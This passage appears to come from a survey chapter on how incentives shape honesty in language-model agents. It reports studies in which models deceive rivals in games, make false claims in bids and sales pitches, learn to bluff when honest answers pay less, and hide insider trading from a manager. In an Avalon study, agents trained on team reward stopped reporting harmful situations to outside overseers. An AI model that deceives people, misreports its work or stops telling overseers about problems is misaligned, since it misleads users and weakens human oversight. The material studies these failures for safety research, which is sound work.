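The agents described so far had to develop a code before any of their signals could be false. Language models start with English, so their statements can be false from the start. If a model's sales pitch says a smartwatch case is silicone when it isn't, the claim is false whatever buyers have learned to expect. Developers also usually train these models to be truthful before anyone puts them in a game.

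Researchers can give a language model an incentive in two ways. They can describe a payoff in a prompt, or they can train the model with rewards for its results, which changes its weights. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model no actual reward, so its response to the described payoff depends on its earlier training. Studies that only use prompts therefore can't show how training with rewards would change the model.

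### The sales manager's game in English

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sales manager's role from Crawford and Sobel's game. They told each model the exact demand, the bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked it for one short message. They tested every model on the same 200 levels of demand at five biases. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed honesty. Including some later tests, they collected 39,569 messages. The receiver was a statistical program that learned to estimate demand from the messages.

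The table compares the information in the messages with the most that any equilibrium allows. On this scale, 1 means the receiver can always tell which of 20 equal ranges demand lies in. The averages exclude Llama 3.3, which broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Best equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
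| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Information fell as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at every positive bias it was 1.8 to 4.5 times the equilibrium value. People who play this game in laboratory experiments also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

The models typically sent the true figure plus their bias. With demand at 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, they would send 0.52, and a receiver that knew the rule could subtract 0.12 to recover the true figure. A sender that always followed this rule would lose no information, so the decline in the table means that some messages departed from it. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference.

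The message 0.52 is a lie if the number stands for demand, but it is also exactly the output this manager would recommend. Nearly all the messages were bare numbers, and the prompt didn't specify which of the two a number should mean. So even a sender that can use English can send a message with no settled meaning.

Adding the bias once is the first step of the adjustment that kept exact figures from being an equilibrium. The language models stopped after that step, and they got no feedback between messages that could have led them further. Senders trained by reinforcement learning inside the game, such as those of Calvano and colleagues, do get such feedback.

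Some of the models could produce the strategic answer. The four newer models, which reason at length before they answer, often named a correct interval when the prompt stated how many intervals the best equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The four older models almost never did.

In a further test, the prompt gave a number of intervals that no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, which suggests that it was working the answer out. The other models did so in at most 2%, so they may simply have been fitting intervals to whatever number they got. (The study nearly missed all this. Its first receiver program read "Interval 7" as the number 7, and scored GPT-5.5's exact seven-interval code as having only two intervals.)

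The newer models' openness wasn't simply a lack of ability, nor was it honesty under pressure, because vagueness would not have reduced their losses. When the receiver allows for the bias, a sender loses less by revealing everything than it does in the best equilibrium. If the receiver took the numbers at face value, a sender that added its bias would lose nothing. The hint about the equilibrium increased the models' own losses in 29 of 32 cases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

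### A secret worth keeping

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in a game where one agent can benefit from keeping a secret. Four agents, each run by a different model, talk and then each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms hold food and one is deadly. An agent scores 2 if it is alone in a room with food, 1 if two agents share the room, 0 if three or more do, and −1 in the deadly room. The prompt instructs every agent to maximise its own score. It also tells one agent which room is deadly and that this information is secret.

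If everyone knows which room is deadly and spreads out, two agents eat alone and two share, for a total of $2+2+1+1=6$. If one agent walks into the deadly room and the others spread out, the total is $2+2+2-1=5$. A team reward therefore favours a warning. But the informed agent scores 2 if another agent goes to the deadly room, and only 1.5 on average after a warning, if all four are equally likely to end up sharing. With weight $w$ on each of the others' payoffs, its reward is $2+3w$ in the first case and $1.5+4.5w$ in the second, so a warning gives the higher reward once $w$ exceeds one third, as in the example with two food sites.

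The prompt effectively set $w$ to zero, and the informed agent deceived the others in 73% of 392 runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, to include silence. The two Claude models mostly proposed the deadly room to another agent, while Grok mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that sent another agent there. An informed agent made a false statement about a room or about its own knowledge in only one run.

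When all the agents were told that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, fell from 90% to 0%. But the number of runs with false statements rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information. Lies were therefore rare in the original game partly because the other agents did not know there was anything to ask about.

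Deceiving the others also gained the informed agent very little. It ended up alone with food in about 91% of runs whether it was honest or not, partly because the other agents often doubted honest warnings. Even when the informed agent named the deadly room outright, at least one agent entered it in 81% of runs.

### Bids and threats

False statements are much more common when a model has to promote itself. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two models bid for a contract, each with a private description of its true abilities, costs and deadlines. Another model, acting as the client, chose between them based only on their statements. Nothing in the standard prompt permitted lying, yet 84% to 94% of the sessions with a single round of bids contained at least one false claim, and the average was more than three per session.

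Ying and colleagues also let the bidders review a session and rewrite their own instructions. This lies between a prompted and a trained incentive, because past results change later behaviour but the weights stay the same. When the prompt allowed deception, one model, Qwen3-Max, raised its share of winning bids from 12% to 56% and also made more false claims.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' statements about their future actions. Twenty agents, all run by GPT-5 mini, built up industry and weapons, attacked their neighbours and used up a shared natural resource. Each turn they could announce whom they would attack next, if anyone. The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else. By this measure, 44% of announcements were lies when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% were lies when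 the prompt permitted it.

In most of these lies, the agent either didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named. Permission mainly affected the second kind, which rose from 17% to 34% of announcements. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of all announcements, though this share also depends on how often they promised peace.

The 44% is weak evidence of intent to mislead, because an agent acted one turn after its announcement, when it had new information about its neighbours' weapons. Calling off an attack on a neighbour that has just armed itself is ordinary prudence. New information can't explain the false claims in the bids, which were about the bidders' own abilities at the time.

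### Trained on what the audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) applied the incentive while training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

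Another language model then checked the messages against the source material. The table shows how many it flagged as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Model and task | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
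| Qwen, social media | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The invented silicone case comes from this experiment. In another example, a trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

In their summary, El and Zou describe the largest change as a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The increase is real, but more than nine in ten messages still passed the check after training, and Llama's posts became more accurate.

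Winning and lying are also less closely linked than the summary suggests. After training on winning pitches, Qwen misrepresented products about 50% more often, but its pitches beat those of the untrained model in only 50.1% of comparisons. Llama's social media posts won more often after training, and fewer of them were false. Some of the change may come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of which messages the audience picks. A control trained on randomly chosen messages would show whether it does.

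### A bargainer paid by its own profit

In 2023 Pan and colleagues found that training language agents for a higher score made them behave less ethically. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, extended this work to bargaining, and their experiment is the closest to a direct test of individual reward. A buyer and a seller each have a private limit, the worst price they would accept. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and a price. They trade at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, and get nothing if that never happens.

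A language model rated the bargainers' honesty about their limits from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information. Five untrained models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit and the other side didn't know theirs. But the better-informed agent usually got less than half of the gains from trade, so misleading the other side wasn't profitable. It tended to settle for a modest deal, while its uninformed opponent opened with an ambitious price.

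The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with its own share of the gains as the reward. Nothing in the reward favoured deception, and the training penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Honesty fell by 0.35 points in trained buyers and by up to 0.72 in trained sellers, and it also fell for goods in price ranges that the training hadn't covered. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% to 47% of the available gains. In one version they pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money.

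Part of the fall in the ratings may reflect tougher offers, because the rater read whole transcripts, including prices. In one example, the trained and untrained models sent almost the same bland messages, and only their prices differed. A test without messages helps to separate the effect of the messages from that of the offers. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared in this test, so it had depended on messages. The trained seller still got high prices, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%.

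Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one set of weights to play both buyer and seller, with each role rewarded for its own profit. Prices moved in the seller's favour, although an agent bargaining with its own copy might be expected to settle on an even split. Sellers became less honest and fewer negotiations succeeded, which cut the total gains by up to 14 percentage points. This fits the earlier derivation, in which shared weights give an agent no stake in its copy's payoff.

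In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model rewarded for its own gains moved from naive haggling to sophisticated persuasion. It made more than twice the gains of much larger models that lacked this training. Because persuasion can be truthful, this is evidence of skill rather than dishonesty.

### When an honest answer pays less than a bluff

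Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculated how much an honest answer has to pay to survive training. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short program and reports whether it is correct or buggy. The answer "correct" always earns $b$, because the reward doesn't check it. The answer "buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program really fails. If the program is buggy and the model succeeds in finding such an input with probability $p$, honesty pays better on average when

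$$p\,r>b$$

One model had a success rate of 0.735, so the reward for an honest answer had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

This rule predicted training outcomes well. Across logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics, honesty never collapsed when $pr/b$ was above 1. Below 1 it usually did, but a model just under the threshold could recover if practice raised its success rate before bluffing took over. Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

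A model that solved logic puzzles started with a success rate of 0.66 and a ratio of 0.92. When the researchers trained it on this reward from the beginning, its share of honest answers fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to 47% at most. When they first trained it on a reward for valid proofs only, it stayed at least 67% honest under the same later reward. But the first stage had also raised its success rate to 0.77, which brings the ratio to $0.92\times0.77/0.66\approx1.07$. Honest answers now earned more reward than dishonest ones, so the result doesn't show that an honest habit resisted an incentive to be dishonest.

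A collapsed model can still encode the right answer in its internal activity. In one of the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple read-out of that activity before training, and it could still identify the right answer after the model had learned to bluff.

### Habits and incentives

Honesty from earlier training may resist a private incentive, or it may last only until training applies that incentive. The prompted experiments don't support a general resistance. Models were very open in the sales manager's game, where openness was also their best choice, but they often misled others in the games with secrets and bids. When the payoff stated in a prompt conflicts with a trained habit, which one a model follows depends on the model and the situation.

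A stronger habit of honesty can prevail even when it leaves the model worse off. Casey and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, that deceived the other agents in 86% of runs. Extra honesty training, which used none of their games, cut this to 6%. The model then ended up alone with food in 37% of runs instead of 80%, though partly because the other agents ran faster and could act on its warnings first.

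When the reward changes the model's weights, the evidence favours the second reading. Training on profit made bargainers less honest without any reward for deception, and training that rewarded bluffs more nearly eliminated honest answers in some runs. But "only until the incentive is trained in" is too simple, because training reduces honesty only as far as dishonesty is rewarded more than the honest alternatives the model can find. El and Zou's models stayed mostly accurate because an audience can also prefer a true message.

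The models trained in these honesty tests were also small, with at most about eight billion parameters, and their training was short. We therefore can't infer from the results how quickly the same rewards would change a frontier model that has had much more honesty training. A better test would be to train such a model on a game like Four Bridges at several reward weights and see whether its warnings disappear below a weight of one third.

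## Language-model teams trained on a shared reward, 2025 to 2026

Developers who train language models to work in teams mostly reward the team's overall result. Assigning credit is especially hard with these teams, because a team may write millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) on one task, and only a few of its messages may have decided the result.

### Whom to train

Moonshot AI avoided much of this difficulty by training only the agent that coordinates the team. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), this agent splits up a task, creates helpers and gives each of them a piece. Moonshot froze the helpers' weights to avoid unclear credit and unstable training. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide's summary of the method, credit is unclear because a correct answer doesn't mean that every helper did well.

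Because this scheme trains only the coordinator, the helpers can't learn to mislead it or to write more accurate reports. The coordinator can learn which instructions produce usable answers and which reports need checking.

Moonshot also rewarded the coordinator for creating helpers, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*. Such a reward could encourage pointless delegation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a countermeasure called Critical Steps, which penalises a coordinator that only appears to be getting work done in parallel.

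*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model from September 2026, learned from a reward that combined the team's result with a collaboration bonus and a penalty for slowness. Eccles and colleagues had already shown the limits of this approach with their bonuses for speaking and listening. A collaboration bonus makes agents' messages more accurate only if the measure of collaboration distinguishes true messages from false ones.

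The MAPoRL method (Park and colleagues, 2025) rewards models for correct answers and for discussion that corrects or persuades others, according to *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Rewarding persuasion carries the same risk as rewarding a speaker for influence. If the reward also depends on the answer being correct, it favours arguments for the right answer, but those arguments may still be false.

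The simplest choice is to train every agent on the team's result without dividing the credit among them. Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning did this with Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model well below the current frontier.

### One score for nine agents

An Avalon team learns in five steps:

1. One agent acts as chief executive. It reads the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists, each with a role such as data engineer.
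2. All the agents run on the same weights and differ only in what they have read. They work at the same time on shared files, post to channels, send each other direct messages and report to the chief executive.
3. The training program adds up the rewards that all the agents earned, for example by passing software tests, and subtracts small penalties for such things as failed commands.
4. It does this for 16 separate attempts at the same task and compares the totals.
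5. It then makes everything that the agents wrote in an above-average attempt more probable, and everything they wrote in a below-average attempt less probable.

The size of the change depends on a number called the advantage. If attempt $i$ earned a total of $R_i$, and the 16 totals have mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual formula is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

(For tasks such as building wealth over a long period, the researchers used a different formula that makes agents more cautious.) Every token that any agent wrote in the attempt gets the same $A_i$. The program doesn't train on text that an agent only received, such as instructions and teammates' messages.

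Suppose four of the 16 attempts succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Every token in a successful attempt then gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in a failed one gets −0.58. If a tester in a successful attempt wrongly reported that a program worked, and a teammate caught the mistake, training reinforces the false report as strongly as the correction. Training also discourages any accurate reports that testers made in failed attempts.

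These errors cancel out only over many attempts. If teams succeed 30% of the time when the tester's report is true and 20% when it is false, the earlier formula for noise from teammates implies that it takes about 300 attempts for the difference to reach two standard errors. Zarov and colleagues' batches reached about 14,400 attempts per update late in training, though they spread these over many kinds of task. They doubt that the method alone would be enough for teams of hundreds of agents.

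Each attempt also had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. The limit matters because without it, a single agent that eventually finished all the work would earn as much as a team working in parallel. When time is limited, dividing the work and sending the messages needed to divide it can raise the reward.

After 200 updates, the average score on 16 tests not used in training had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. A team with eight hires beat the same model working alone by 3.6 points on average. But most of this gain didn't depend on communication. On the tests where teams did better, a single agent that had to write as much as the team recovered about four fifths of the gain. When eight agents worked separately and the model then chose one of their answers, the result came within a point of the team's average. The team's main advantage was speed, as it took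 only about a third as long as the single agent to write the same amount.

Messages seem to have mattered more when the work had to be divided. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks, the team scored 37.0% and the separate agents scored 25.2%.

### Reviews and offers of help

Zarov and colleagues had a language model search the teams' records for peer reviews, meaning messages that evaluate a teammate's work and give a verdict. During training, the share of attempts with at least one review rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to about 60%.

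Longer attempts could explain much of the increase in reviews. As the time limit rose, the average attempt grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. If agents wrote reviews at random and at a constant rate, the share of attempts with at least one would have risen to about

$$1-(1-0.40)^{2.5/1.3}\approx 63\%$$

even if the agents had not changed at all. But they did also review more intensively. The number of tokens they spent on writing and reading reviews tripled, from about 900 to 2,900 per hour, and job titles for reviewers went from 13% to 26% of hires. The same calculation would raise the share with plans or offers of help from 10% to only 18%, so most of that increase reflects a change in behaviour.

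Some reviews corrected false reports. In one task, a verifier recomputed a teammate's design for an optical component and got a score of 0.00148, but the teammate had reported 0.167681. The teammate then checked its program and agreed that there was a bug. In another task, an analyst found that a teammate's betting model lost money on new data, and the chief executive stopped the betting. Reviewers also made mistakes. One wrongly corrected a colleague's reading of a molecule, and the colleague had to correct the reviewer.

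A shared reward gives agents good reason to do this kind of checking, because a verifier gains from finding a teammate's bug and the teammate gains from admitting it. Under individual reward, the verifier might have spent the time on its own work and the teammate might have defended its figure. However, Zarov and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate useful reviews, so we can't infer from them how many false reports went uncorrected.

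Among teams with five to eight hires, results were best when coordination took 15% to 20% of working time and below average when it took more than 40%. This fits the theory of teams, in which loyal members stay silent when a message isn't worth the time. The effect was small, though, and harder problems may have both lowered scores and required more discussion.

### Reports that teammates could check

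Zarov and colleagues did not measure whether messages between agents were true, so we can't tell from an increase in reviews and offers of help how often an agent misreported its own progress, or whether this changed after training.

These messages weren't cheap talk either, because teammates could check them. Any agent could open another's trace, a record of everything that agent had read or written, including its reasoning. If an agent falsely claimed to have run a test, its teammates could find the evidence there. The agents used these traces often. In software teams with a lead engineer, the chief executive opened the lead's trace 25 times as often as those of other specialists.

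If Avalon's agents do report accurately to each other, there are at least three possible reasons: they share a reward, they can inspect each other's work, and the model may have been truthful to begin with. A simple way to separate the first two would be to stop agents in some teams from seeing each other's traces and check whether their reports become less accurate.

The study also has no teams trained on individual reward, so it can't show that a shared reward caused the reviews and offers of help. The researchers could train each agent only on its own rewards and keep everything else the same, because the training system links each reward to a particular agent's action. By the earlier derivation, shared weights alone wouldn't give agents a stake in each other's results. But training on human text, the chief executive's instructions and the message board could all encourage agents to behave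 like helpful colleagues.

The cooperative habits did not carry over to every other setting. Zarov and colleagues tested versions of the model in a stag hunt, a game in which eight agents each choose between a safe payoff of 4 and a better one that they get only if at least six of them choose it. The share that took the risk fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. In their reasoning, the agents talked more about the danger that others wouldn't join, but not more about their own interests. Training on a shared reward therefore didn't make the model more willing to rely on others when payoffs were separate. (Reports to human overseers, which earned nothing in training, also became rarer in two of three tests.)

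### The value of a message in bits

The reward in Avalon is the same for all of a team's messages. Chen and colleagues' CoSIR method instead scores each statement separately, which requires a task simple enough for a program to calculate every statement's value.

Two to four agents must choose the best of four options. A hidden table rates each option as −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, such as safety, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees part of the table, and they discuss it in ordinary English. In some versions, the ratings visible to all agents favour a wrong option, so the agents can find the right one only by sharing their private information.

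A program keeps track of which ratings each agent has seen or heard. It considers all the complete tables that fit an agent's information and calculates the share in which each option comes out best. Let $P(y^*\mid K_i)$ be the probability that agent $i$'s information $K_i$ gives to the truly best option $y^*$. The team surprisal is

$$\Phi=-\sum_i\log_2 P(y^*\mid K_i)$$

This number is 0 when everyone's information makes the right option certain, and it rises as the right option looks less likely. A message's basic value is how much it lowers the number.

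For example, suppose only one agent knows that Option A is safe, and A is the best option. Hearing that A is safe raises the probability that each of two listeners assigns to A from ¼ to ½. Each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits in total. The actual reward is 30% lower, because listeners in this game miss an ordinary message 30% of the time. If both listeners already know the rating, repeating it is worth nothing. The program also deducts 0.01 for every statement to discourage repetition.

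This is close to a difference reward with silence as the default act, but the program assumes an ideal listener instead of observing a real one. A speaker can therefore get credit for a useful fact even if its teammates ignore it. Many earlier agents failed to invent a code because speaking brought no reward until someone listened, and this approach removes that problem.

The agents have to learn to listen as well, so CoSIR gives them separate rewards for choosing an option that fits the information they have received and for adding up the ratings correctly. It also rewards requests for ratings, according to how much a truthful answer would lower the team's surprisal.

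### The useful falsehood

If the reward depended only on lower surprisal, an agent could earn it by inventing a rating that happened to favour the best option. Chen and colleagues saw that such a rating would help the team choose correctly, but they added rules to keep it from earning a reward.

Inventing facts at random wouldn't help on average, but an agent that already knows something can do better than guess. Suppose a listener thinks options A and B are equally likely to be best. The speaker has private evidence that gives A a 0.8 probability of being best, but its message has room for only one rating. A true rating would raise the listener's probability for A to 0.6, while a more impressive invented one would raise it to 0.8. The table shows how much each message would lower the listener's surprisal on average.

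| Message | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| True rating | $0.8\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.5}$ | 0.15 bits |
| Invented rating, from a speaker with evidence | $0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5}$ | 0.28 bits |
| Invented rating, from a speaker that is guessing | $0.5\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5}$ | −0.32 bits |

The falsehood is worth almost twice as much as the truth here because it makes the listener's belief match the speaker's. It helps the listener identify the best option, but the rating it reports is made up. A shared interest in the right choice gives the speaker a reason to be informative, but a reason to be truthful only when the truth is the best way to inform.

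The same thing could happen in a software team. A reviewer that suspects a bug but hasn't run any tests might write that the tests fail, since this is more likely to get the author's attention than a suspicion. If there is a bug, the author fixes it, the team scores higher, and training reinforces the false report. Over time, teammates might learn to read "the tests fail" as "I suspect a bug". But until then a teammate might waste hours looking for a test result that doesn't exist, and anyone who relied on the ordinary meaning would still be misled.

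CoSIR's program accepts every rating as given, so it would never learn to discount invented ones. Chen and colleagues therefore have the program check whether a statement is true and whether the speaker had a basis for it, either in its own part of the table or in a teammate's report. The reward depends on both checks.

| Statement | Credit for its effect on the team | Fixed deduction |
|---|---|---|
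| True and supported, helps | Full gain | 0.01 |
| True and supported, misleads for now | None | 0.01 |
| False, but faithfully passed on | None | 0.01 |
| Invented, helps | None | 0.05 |
| Invented, misleads | Full loss | 0.05 |

A true statement can mislead because even the best option may have a poor rating on some attribute. If listeners hear that rating first, the option looks worse until they learn its other ratings. Without a special rule, training would discourage agents from reporting such ratings.

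The extra penalty for fabrication, 0.04, is small compared with the one bit or more that a well-chosen statement can earn. Most of the protection against fabrication comes from the rule that an invented statement earns nothing, even if it turns out to be true.

The rules remove the incentive to lie, but not the incentive to withhold evidence. A true rating that counts against the best option earns −0.01, while leaving it out earns 0. An agent that already suspects which option is best would therefore earn slightly more by reporting only the evidence for that option. In the terms used earlier, its messages would be truthful but would withhold part of what it knows.

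### Training on statements or on outcomes

Chen and colleagues trained three models with four to eight billion parameters and tested them on seven other collaborative tasks. They also trained Outcome-RL versions on the same rating tables, but rewarded these only for the team's final result. The table gives the average score over the seven tasks.

| Model | Before training | Outcome-RL | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
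| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6% | 47.8% | 51.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7% | 30.2% | 33.7% |

Training on the team's result alone helped only a little, and CoSIR helped more with all three models. Many of the differences on individual tests were within the normal variation between runs. Outcome-RL did slightly better than CoSIR on one test with Gemma.

CoSIR's advantage comes from more than the value of information. It also rewards questions, correct sums and sensible private choices, none of which Outcome-RL rewards directly. It compares 16 possible messages at the same point in the same conversation, which makes it much easier to judge a single message's value. Avalon compares 16 whole attempts, in which every agent may have acted differently. The experiment is good evidence that detailed feedback teaches collaboration faster than a final score does, but it doesn't show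 which part of the feedback matters most.

After CoSIR training, agents shared more of what they knew. In HiddenBench, a test that gives each agent private facts about a group decision, the share of those facts that agents disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B, and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. Gemma's agents still did not disclose most of their private facts, although they had no conflict of interest.

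A language model rated whole conversations. By its ratings, agents ignored their teammates' input in 26.3% of conversations before training and 22.8% after. Withholding of information did not improve, occurring in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% after. This doesn't necessarily contradict the higher disclosure rates, because agents can share more facts and still leave out an important one.

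In one example, four agents divided lists among themselves and had to count how often the word "delta" appeared in them. One trained agent reported that its list contained none, but it also posted the list, which contained two. A teammate noticed the mistake, and the team got the right total. The untrained agents repeated their counts without showing their lists, and all four agreed on a wrong answer. Sharing the underlying data can therefore make a team's conclusions more accurate even when its members still make false statements.

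Chen and colleagues didn't count false statements before and after training, and they didn't train a version without the rules against fabrication. We therefore don't know how often agents would learn to tell useful falsehoods, or how well the rules prevent this outside the rating table. The rules also depend on a program with access to the whole table and a record of which agent has seen which part. Most real tasks have no such program, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to assess information.

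### Dividing the credit between agents

Other methods from 2026 still measure success by the team's result but estimate each agent's contribution. According to Zarov and colleagues' summary, Dr. MAS and Stronger-MAS calculate separate advantages for individual agents or turns. Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization estimates how the team would have done without a particular agent, much like Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards.

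Crediting each agent separately should reduce careless errors. If a tester makes a false report and a teammate corrects it, a good estimate of each agent's contribution would give the teammate credit for the correction and give the tester none for the false report.

But more precise credit would still reward useful falsehoods, because the team's result depends on what a message leads others to do, whether or not the message is true. Agents might even learn such falsehoods faster. If the reviewer's invented test failure leads the author to find a real bug, the reviewer gets full credit for the improvement, since the bug would have stayed without the reviewer. Avalon's method would spread the same credit over every token in the attempt, so it would take longer to single out the false statement.

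Rewarding an agent by comparing the result with and without it could also weaken its incentive to give accurate reports that change nothing. A reviewer that checks a correct program and reports no problems gets no credit, because the program would have been correct anyway. If checking takes time, the reviewer might learn to approve work without looking at it, at least while bugs are rare.

Designers could combine these approaches by calculating credit from the team's result and also checking some factual claims, such as whether an agent ran the tests it mentions. Avalon's traces already contain the evidence for such a check. Designers could also train truthfulness in a simple environment like the rating table, then train the team on real tasks. Chen and colleagues showed that some of what agents learned from the rating table carries over to other tasks, but not whether it would survive further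 training on the team's result alone.

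## What teams of language models tell people outside the team, 2018 to 2026

Avalon's shared score gives teammates a reason to report bugs to each other, but not to the user. The user's payoff isn't part of the team's reward, and writing to the user takes time that the team could spend on work that counts toward its score.

Suppose a software team notices that its program passes the tests only because the tests are faulty, and it expects to earn 10 more points from them. If the team tells the user, it loses 0.1 points in time, and there is a one in five chance that the user then halts the work. The team therefore loses $0.1+0.2\times10=2.1$ points on average by sending the message and gains nothing. If the reward also included the user's payoff with weight $u$, and the message were worth $B$ to the user, the team would gain by sending it whenever $uB$ exceeded 2.1.

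Neither team reward nor individual reward gives any weight to the user's interests, but individual reward can give agents a reason to expose each other's faults. If two agents compete for the user's next job, each gains by revealing that the other relied on faulty tests. If they shared a reward, both would lose by revealing this, so the user may learn less from a team than from competing agents.

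All this concerns only incentives. If a model already has a habit of telling people about problems, a reward that doesn't account for outsiders might leave that habit unchanged or gradually weaken it.

### Refusing without reporting

Zarov and colleagues checked what happened to this habit as they trained Avalon-M1-Mini on a shared score. They took ten versions of the model, from update 50 to update 200, and ran each one 30 times in three invented situations. In the first, agents could take control from a human committee. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack that would get them credit for tasks they couldn't solve. In the third, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In each situation, the agents could report to someone outside the group, such as an independent inspector or a regulator.

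| Situation | Harmful act | Reports at update 50 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No agent took control | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs from update 100 on |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined in | 77% of runs | 20% at update 100, at most 3% from update 150 on, 0% from update 186 on |
| Doctored report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at updates 165–170, 68% at update 190, 53% at update 200 |

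The agents kept refusing to do harm, but in two of the three situations they almost stopped telling anyone about it. Up to update 180, at least one agent in nearly every cyberattack run still considered alerting the people in charge of the evaluation. The share of runs where this happened dropped to 70% only at update 200.

With 30 runs per version, a version with no reports could still have a true reporting rate of up to about 10%, but a fall from 23 runs with reports to none is far too large to be chance. From update 186 on, the researchers had to use a different version of the model for the agents urging the attack. Reports had already nearly vanished by then, so the switch can't explain the decline.

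The evidence from the engineers is weaker because their reporting fell and then recovered, and the difference between the first and last versions was not statistically significant. Zarov and colleagues also counted individual engineers here but whole runs in the other two situations, so the low point overstates how often the regulator would have heard nothing. If four engineers each report independently with a probability of 37%, at least one of them reports 84% of the time. In the takeover situation, a run counted if any of the eight agents reported, and hardly any runs met that standard.

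Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded the model for telling anyone outside the team. This fits the argument about incentives, but they did not isolate the cause. The lack of reward also doesn't explain why the engineers' reporting recovered, since training did not start to reward reports halfway through.

The researchers also did not isolate the effect of sharing the reward. A single agent that learns from its own score would also earn nothing for an outside report, and the researchers lacked the computing power to train one on the same tasks for comparison. They point to earlier research in which single agents also blew the whistle less often when their tasks were more complex or when they had more alternatives to reporting.

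Being in a group might affect how agents behave, whatever the reward is. People who witness an emergency together often leave it to each other to call for help, and Zarov and colleagues mention this as a parallel. An easy way to find out would be to put a single agent in the same situations at each stage of training.

### A tip about a merger

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams but does not train either on a reward for its results. In its simulation, a model manages a firm's investments. Public advice is to hold a certain stock, but a private tip reveals that a merger is coming. The model decides whether to trade on the tip, explains its decision to a manager, and then answers a direct question about what it knew.

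A single agent did the whole trading task. In a team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and wrote the report. The researchers tested seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, under four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure.

| Behaviour | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason in the report, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
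| Kept hiding it when asked, among those that had hidden it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| All three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

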